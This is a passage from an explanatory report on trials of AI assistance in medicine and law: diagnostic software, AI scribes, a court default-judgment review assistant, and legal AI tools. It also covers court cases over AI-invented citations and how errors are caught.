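| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

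The software's users improved by 11 points. The physicians with ordinary references improved by just as much, but took more than twice as long.

Prof. Valmed ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases when it worked alone. Physicians with ordinary references did slightly better, so they would have had little to gain by following it. In an earlier trial from the same German university, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used ChatGPT were more accurate but slower, taking 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the control group. A finding that language models speed up or slow down diagnosis may therefore apply only to the tool, cases and kind of user tested.

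The ALLIANCE trial does not establish that the software saved time without reducing accuracy. With about 120 answers in each group, the difference in accuracy is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way, even before allowing for each physician having given three answers. Taken at face value, the software saved 112 seconds per case and led to 1.7 more wrong diagnoses per hundred, or about 110 minutes saved for each additional wrong diagnosis. At the pessimistic end of the range, it saved about 14 minutes for each one. The results are also consistent with an improvement in accuracy.

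Physicians using Prof. Valmed also became more overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, widening the gap from 17 points to 24. MedPage Today reports that the control group was overconfident too, and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 36% of the software's users said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it, although more than 80% said they would use it again.

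### AI note-writing

Doctors spend much of their day writing notes, and AI scribes are meant to cut that time by drafting the notes for them. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a trial published in NEJM AI, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two commercial scribes or to neither. The researchers measured writing time from the record system's logs, which show how long each physician had a note open for writing, so the result doesn't depend on physicians' impressions of how much time they saved.

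Over two months and about 72,000 visits, physicians with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which was not statistically significant. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't show that either product is better.

Physicians used the scribe, Nabla, in only about 30% of visits, and the averages include the visits without it. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, and those were otherwise typical, the scribe cut writing time in them by about a third. A hospital that wants larger savings would need to find out why physicians didn't use it in the other visits. They may have had good reasons, such as a patient who objected to the recording or a visit that needed only two lines of notes.

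The evidence on errors is much weaker. Physicians reported that they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. This shows that the scribes made mistakes and that physicians caught some of them, but physicians can't report those they missed. To measure the escape rate, independent reviewers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits. *One note in three* audited scribes' drafts, which can estimate the model's error rate but not the physician's catch rate.

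In a smaller trial in Japan, clinicians worked with notes that a language model helped to draft. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the researchers rated these notes better in every respect they assessed than notes clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. The trial was a pilot, so its findings need confirmation.

### Reviewing default judgments

Legal documents are easier to audit than consultations, because the evidence for the right answer is usually in the file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used this to study debt collection in Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a company sues over a debt it has bought and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask the court to rule in its favour by default. Court staff must first check that the papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about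 four minutes per case, and a typical file has 55 pages.

The researchers built a "Default Assistant" on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It looks for evidence on each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and cites the passages it relied on, which the user can open in the original document.

The reviewers in the experiment were 66 law students, not court staff. After 80 minutes of training designed with a research attorney from the court, each student reviewed 12 real cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the AI assistant. Three trained research assistants, also law students, had checked each case separately, and their majority decision served as the reference answer.

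On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. The time savings were statistically significant for five requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%. The savings for the other two, 7% and 18%, could be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy came mostly from fewer false alarms. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Worledge and colleagues published for each requirement, and may be off by one or two because of rounding.

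| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |

Of the 76 errors that the assistant's users avoided, 68 were rejections of something the plaintiff had done properly. With a defect in the papers as the signal, the students' sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 1.9 to 2.6, while their criterion (*c*) stayed at about 0.3. So the assistant seems to have helped them tell sound papers from defective ones without making them more or less inclined to object. The calculation is rough because it pools requirements of very different difficulty.

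Of the 14 defects that assisted students missed, seven concerned the debtor's address, where they caught 12 of 19 and unaided students caught 13. Another three concerned the chain of title, the record of who has owned the debt since the original lender gave up on it. Both groups missed half of the chain-of-title defects. Eleven reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment entirely; assisted students let two of these cases through and unaided students let three through. With so few serious defects, the experiment can't show whether the assistant prevents the worst outcomes.

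Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for assisted students. The combination gain of about one point over the assistant alone is not statistically significant, but a positive gain is unusual. Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they also accepted some that unaided students avoided. The citations may have helped, since students could check a recommendation by reading one highlighted passage instead of searching the file.

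The benefit for the court could be larger or smaller than for the students. Experienced staff already know where to look, so they may save less time. But they also work faster and appear to miss far more defects. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students rejected most such cases, probably in part because they had an explicit checklist and more time. The court could try the checklist first, which would cost very little.

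The assistant might not shorten the court's reviews. Assisted students needed about 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes per case for seven requirements, and court staff already take about four minutes. The tool would probably be useful to staff because they could do a proper check in the time they have.

### Comparing legal AI tools

Reviewing a file against a list of requirements is narrower than most legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had upper-level law students complete six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. Across the tasks, the students rotated randomly among OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model; Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers; and no AI. A persuasive letter has no answer key, so graders scored the quality of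 the work.

Both tools improved quality overall. By contrast, according to Worledge and colleagues, an earlier trial of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found large gains in efficiency among 59 law students but little or no change in quality.

Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains on five of the six tasks, of roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Productivity here means quality divided by time, not time saved, so a student whose work is 20% better and takes 20% less time is 50% more productive (1.2/0.8 = 1.5). A firm that bills by the hour or has a deadline needs to look at time and quality separately.

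Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, including citations to sources that don't exist. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. This fits with how the tools work, since Vincent AI can retrieve real cases and o1-preview had to rely on what it learned in training. But fabrications were too rare for a trial of this size to measure their rate precisely, and a tool that retrieves real cases can still misdescribe them.

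Because the participants were students, the trial doesn't show how much practising lawyers would gain or how many fabrications they would catch. An experienced litigator might notice an unfamiliar case in her own field and look it up, unless she is short of time.

The form of help also matters in legal work. Worledge and colleagues summarise a trial by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The law firm in the lease example might do better with a lease that has the relevant passages highlighted than with a two-page summary.

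### Invented citations in court

Courts now regularly catch lawyers who relied on citations a model made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, lawyers in New York filed a brief in March 2023 that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find the cases, and in June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

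Larger firms with better tools have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, in 2025, a retired judge overseeing part of the case found that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong and that at least two cited authorities did not exist. He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the authorities. He ordered the two firms involved to pay about $31,000.

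In each case, the model produced a false citation, and every lawyer who reviewed the brief missed it or didn't check. These cases are direct evidence that errors go undetected, and they are more convincing than any laboratory study can be, because the lawyers had strong reasons to be careful.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had many hundreds of entries by the end of 2025, but that number can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Suppose courts identified 500 bad filings one year out of a million prepared with AI, and 1,000 the next year out of four million. The count would have doubled while the rate fell by half, from 0.05% to 0.025%.

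The numerator is also incomplete, because a filing enters the database only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it. If opposing lawyers start checking every citation, the count will rise even if the number of mistakes doesn't. The count also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes an expert and often a dispute. In *Lacey*, most of the faulty citations had problems other than a nonexistent authority.

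A court could estimate how often filings contain invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If ten out of 2,000 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 0.9%. To get the escape rate for AI-assisted work, the court would also have to ask the lawyers how they had prepared each filing, and some would not admit to using AI. The figure still would not show how many invented cases lawyers had removed before filing, so it couldn't be used to calculate their catch rate.

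### When the right answer becomes known

In legal work, the reference answer is often available on the day the lawyer does the work. A grader can check whether a cited case exists or find the notice period in the lease. But pairs of trained reviewers in Los Angeles agreed only 88% of the time on whether the papers proved the date of the last payment and showed that the claim was brought in time. A persuasive letter has no reference answer, so graders can only judge which version is better.

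A clinic may have no reference answer when the patient leaves, because the right diagnosis can depend on how the illness develops, which treatment can change. Researchers therefore have to choose between experts' opinions of the record, which are available quickly, and the patient's later health, which also depends on luck, money and whether the patient took the medicine. At Penda, experts saw a clear benefit in the records, but there was no statistically significant benefit to patients' health two weeks later.

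How soon a legal mistake is found depends on whether someone has a reason to look for it. In *Mata* the airline did, and found the problem within two weeks. In the Los Angeles debt cases only 6% of defendants respond, so a defective claim may go through without anyone on the other side reading it. The defendant may first learn of the judgment when an employer starts deducting money from their wages. A missing restoration clause can go unnoticed until the tenant moves out, perhaps ten years later.

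Clinicians never discover some of their mistakes. An officer who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will see the patient recover and may conclude that the drug worked. A missed heart defect could take months or years to cause obvious problems, but the trial followed its patients for only 14 days.

Soon after a law firm finishes its work, an audit can find most of the errors the firm missed. A clinic that audits its records also needs to follow patients long enough for wrong treatment to become apparent, and how long that takes depends on the illness.
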